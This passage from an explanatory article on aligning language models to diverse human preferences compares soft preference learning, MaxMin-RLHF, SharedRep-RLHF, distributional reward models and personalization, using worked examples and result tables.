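$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes text that is improbable under the starting model. If $\alpha=\beta$, the last two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. For two outputs, the optimal policy has odds

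$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table shows how often the policy produces $y$ when $\beta$ is 0.1. The starting model has even odds except in the last column.

| $\alpha$ | Labels split 60–40 | Labels from a pool that is 70% A (62–38) | Labels split 50–50, $y$ starts 100 times less likely |
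|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 92% | 9% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 39% |

With $\alpha=1$ and even starting odds, output shares equal label shares. Ordinary training with $\beta=1$ would also produce this match, but it would leave the starting model's own preference at full strength, so the last column would stay at 1%. Neither setting corrects for the pool's narrowness, so the policy trained on the 70% pool still produces $y$ 12 percentage points too often.

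Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared their method with DPO at a raised sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. They also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, their method produced more varied opinions than ordinary DPO and more coherent text than DPO at high temperature. They did not check whether the spread of opinions matched that of any real population.

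The main objection is that some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, which a proportional policy reproduces. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about as often as they would if, for every pair of answers, 84% preferred one and 16% the other. If the 16% were all mistakes, a policy with $\alpha=1$ would give the worse answer 16% of the time, whereas ordinary training would almost never give it. Slocum and colleagues accept this point, and they found that settings between ordinary training and $\alpha=1$ worked best.

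In their mathematics results, more variety made single answers less accurate. On easy school problems, a single answer from the DPO model was right 34% of the time, compared with 24% when $\alpha$ was just 10% above $\beta$. But on hard problems with 128 attempts, the more varied model found a correct answer 58% of the time and the DPO model 49%. A developer could use a low $\alpha$ for factual prompts and a higher one for matters of taste, but would first have to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

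### Optimizing for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training the policy for whichever group it serves worst. With a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the developer has not recorded the annotators' groups, the method infers them. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its annotators' choices, and repeats the last two steps. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

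In the running example, group A's reward model gives $y$ a score of 0.69 and $y'$ a score of −0.69, and group B's does the reverse. Favouring either output makes one group worse off, so the policy produces each output half the time, regardless of how many annotators are in each group.

The result depends on where each group's scale begins. Adding one point to all of group A's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged but makes A look better off, so the MaxMin policy would produce $y$ only 14% of the time. Developers therefore need a rule for putting the groups on a common scale, such as setting each group's average score for the starting model's answers to zero.

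A worst-group rule can also give a tiny group influence far out of proportion to its size. If group B were 1% of the population, 79% of people would prefer $y$, yet the policy would still produce $y$ only half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that standard preference learning already gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. A worst-group rule would also give a reason to any group that could gain by appearing badly served.

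The case for the rule is strongest where a minority has much more at stake. In the earlier college applicant example, always giving essay tips yields a utility of 3 for high-income students and 1 for low-income students. Without a KL penalty, the MaxMin policy would give Pell Grant information 18% of the time and essay tips otherwise, giving each group a utility of 2.64. The high-income majority loses 0.36, while the low-income minority gains 1.64. This calculation requires knowing the utilities, which cannot be inferred from comparisons alone.

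Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2 with simulated annotators, 80% of whom preferred positive film reviews and 20% of whom preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. This conflict was easy to settle because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no output can in the case of $y$ and $y'$.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposing tastes. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Policies trained on 10:1 data beat the untuned model on that group's preferences only 45% to 46% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for MaxMin. However, the MaxMin runs appear to have used evenly split groups, and ordinary training on evenly split data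 scored 52% to 54%. With 50 test prompts, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

### When the worst-off group is small

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that MaxMin brought the groups' scores roughly level only when the minority share reached about 20%.

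Their alternative keeps the MaxMin objective but builds every group's reward from the same set of learned features. The whole dataset determines the features, and each group's comparisons determine how much weight that group puts on each one. In the running example, A's comparisons could teach the model to recognise a stern reply, so B's annotators would only need to show how much B dislikes sternness. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group's own data.

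The authors tested this on school mathematics, with a simulated majority that mostly valued brevity and a minority that mostly valued guiding questions. The table shows how often each policy's answer scored higher by the minority's standard than the answer from a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority share of the data | MaxMin | SharedRep |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
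| 10% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% | 23% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of "up to 20% in win rate", based on the 20-point difference at a 5% minority share. MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%. It also did better at 1% than at 5%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. On film reviews, SharedRep won at every share tested, by 1 to 8 points. The extended version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), adds a dialogue test with a 1% minority. In that test, the minority's average score rose from −0.038 to 0.017, close to the 0.032 obtained with the true rewards.

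These percentages make small minorities look easier to handle than they would be in practice. The dialogue test used 10,000 comparisons, so a 1% minority would have supplied about 100, all following one scoring rule. A pool of 40 people would probably include no one from such a minority. Even if one real B annotator supplied 100 comparisons, those comparisons would be worth fewer than three independent judgments at the running example's correlation.

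### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep everyone's data together but train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, each output has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the predicted share preferring $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. A wide spread signals that something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, affects how people judge the output.

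When the team combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, differences between outputs explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which instructions each annotator followed. The team then scored each output by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of the average. In the version that predicts a probability for each of several score levels, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

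The method also works on disagreement between real annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that ordinary reward models gave similar scores whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair, while models that predicted distributions could identify the divisive responses. A distribution-predicting model could help a developer decide which prompts need a higher $\alpha$.

A single pair isn't enough to determine the spread, however. A 62–38 split fits a mean difference of 0.3 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 10. Halpern and colleagues describe a related result for anonymous data, that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions, if the dataset links them to the same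 person.

The predicted distribution also leaves out who holds which view. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticizes such models for averaging over annotators' identities. In the running example, the model could learn that opinions of both outputs vary, but not that the people who dislike $y$ are the ones who like $y'$.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead fits a small collection of weighted reward models, so that the total weight of the models preferring each output matches the share of people who prefer it. For the 70% pool, models with 62% of the weight would prefer $y$ and the rest would prefer $y'$. If the developer trained a policy on each model and picked one at random, by weight, for every conversation, users would see $y$ about 62% of the time, even if each policy produced only one of the two outputs. The paper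 proves that a small collection can come close to the true shares, but that finding a perfect match is computationally hard in general. The method needs no group labels, but it still reproduces the pool's skew.

### Adapting to each user

Personalized methods avoid choosing one answer for everyone. They usually describe each person's reward as a mixture of components learned from many annotators, then estimate the mixture for a new user from a few of that user's choices. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists three ways to use the resulting reward model: train a separate policy for each user, steer a shared policy during generation, or generate several answers and show the one the user's reward model scores highest. The last two avoid training and storing a policy for each person.

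The shared components can be learned from very few people's choices. In one experiment, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used a Reddit summarization dataset in which only 40 annotators had made enough comparisons to include. It trained on 20 of them and treated the other 20 as new users, adapting to each with 50 comparisons. New users whose tastes are unlike any reflected in the first 20 people's choices would be hard to serve.

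Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained for an average user may suit no real person well. She cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalization on a benchmark of individualized text tasks. Pooled and individual training nearly tied in *PRISM-X*, which suggests that the gains may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

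Personalization also means that a user who prefers $y$ might never see $y'$. If the pair concerns a political question, that user would hear only one side. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow people's information and reinforce their existing views. A detailed record of someone's preferences can also reveal their politics or health, and help a system manipulate them.

Gârbacea replies that a single model for everyone also narrows opinion, citing a study in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. Gârbacea proposes personalizing tone, length and technical level while keeping factual accuracy and protections against harm the same for everyone. Personalization on value-laden topics would need safeguards, such as exposure to other views and the right to inspect and delete one's profile. These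 measures limit the risk, but somebody has to decide where the boundaries lie, and if the public is to decide, the developer again needs a representative sample.

### Group B at 30%, 5% and 0% of the pool

All these methods depend on which preferences the pool contains. The table shows how often the policy produces $y$ when the target population is evenly split, the starting odds are even and $\beta$ is 0.1. The rates are calculated for a developer who knows every annotator's group and has enough data to estimate the preferences of each group in the pool. The last row is for an idealized distributional model that has learned the two groups' scores exactly.

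| Method | B is 30% of the pool | B is 5% | B is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha=1$ | 62% | 77% | 80% |
| MaxMin or SharedRep | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Distribution of scores, using the bottom 1% | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |

Soft Preference Learning does not require an estimate of B's preferences, because it reproduces the pool's shares whatever they are. Combined with post-stratification weights, it would average 50% in the first two columns. It also does not amplify chance errors. With 95 A and 5 B annotators who each judge the pair once, the weighted share typically differs from 50% by 9 points. If the weighted share for $y$ is 59%, the policy produces $y$ 59% of the time with $\alpha=1$ and 98% under ordinary training.

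On this pair, MaxMin needs enough B annotators to show which output B prefers, and five may be too few. On average, one of the five prefers $y$. If two do, B's preference for $y'$ looks weaker than it is, but the policy stays at 50%, because favouring either output would still make one group worse off. About 6% of the time, however, three or more prefer $y$, so both groups appear to favour $y$ and the policy produces it at least 98% of the time. With 30 B annotators, a majority would prefer $y$ in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. A real reward model would reduce these errors by learning from similar pairs. SharedRep reduces them further, but B's weights still have to come from B's annotators.

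If nobody recorded the groups, the method also has to identify them. Suppose it assigns each annotator to the group whose majority they agree with more often on five contested pairs, and that this classifies 94% of people correctly. When B is 30% of the pool, about 87% of those assigned to B belong there. When B is 5%, only 46% do, because the misclassified members of A outnumber the correctly classified members of B. Using 15 contested pairs per annotator raises that 46% to 93%. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering made no mistakes, but their simulated groups were equal in size.

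Scoring by the bottom 1% of a distribution needs no labels, but B's scores must make up more than 1% of that distribution to count. The model also needs enough judgments from B to distinguish a consistent minority from occasional errors.

Personalized models can learn from B users after release. Suppose a model has learned both groups' tastes and initially assumes that a new user belongs to B with probability equal to B's share of the pool. Each time the user chooses B's favoured output, the odds that they belong to B are multiplied by four, and each choice of A's divides those odds by four. If B is 30% of the pool, B becomes more likely than A once the user has chosen B's output one more time than A's. If B is 5%, this takes a lead of three choices. If B is absent, the model has no B group and can adapt to a B user only by combining tastes it learned from A.

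Some of those combinations may work, since 20% of A also prefers $y'$. They would fail where B's preferences depend on something that never varied in A's comparisons, such as a form of address in B's language. If the B members who joined differ from those who didn't, MaxMin and SharedRep will protect the preferences of the members who joined.
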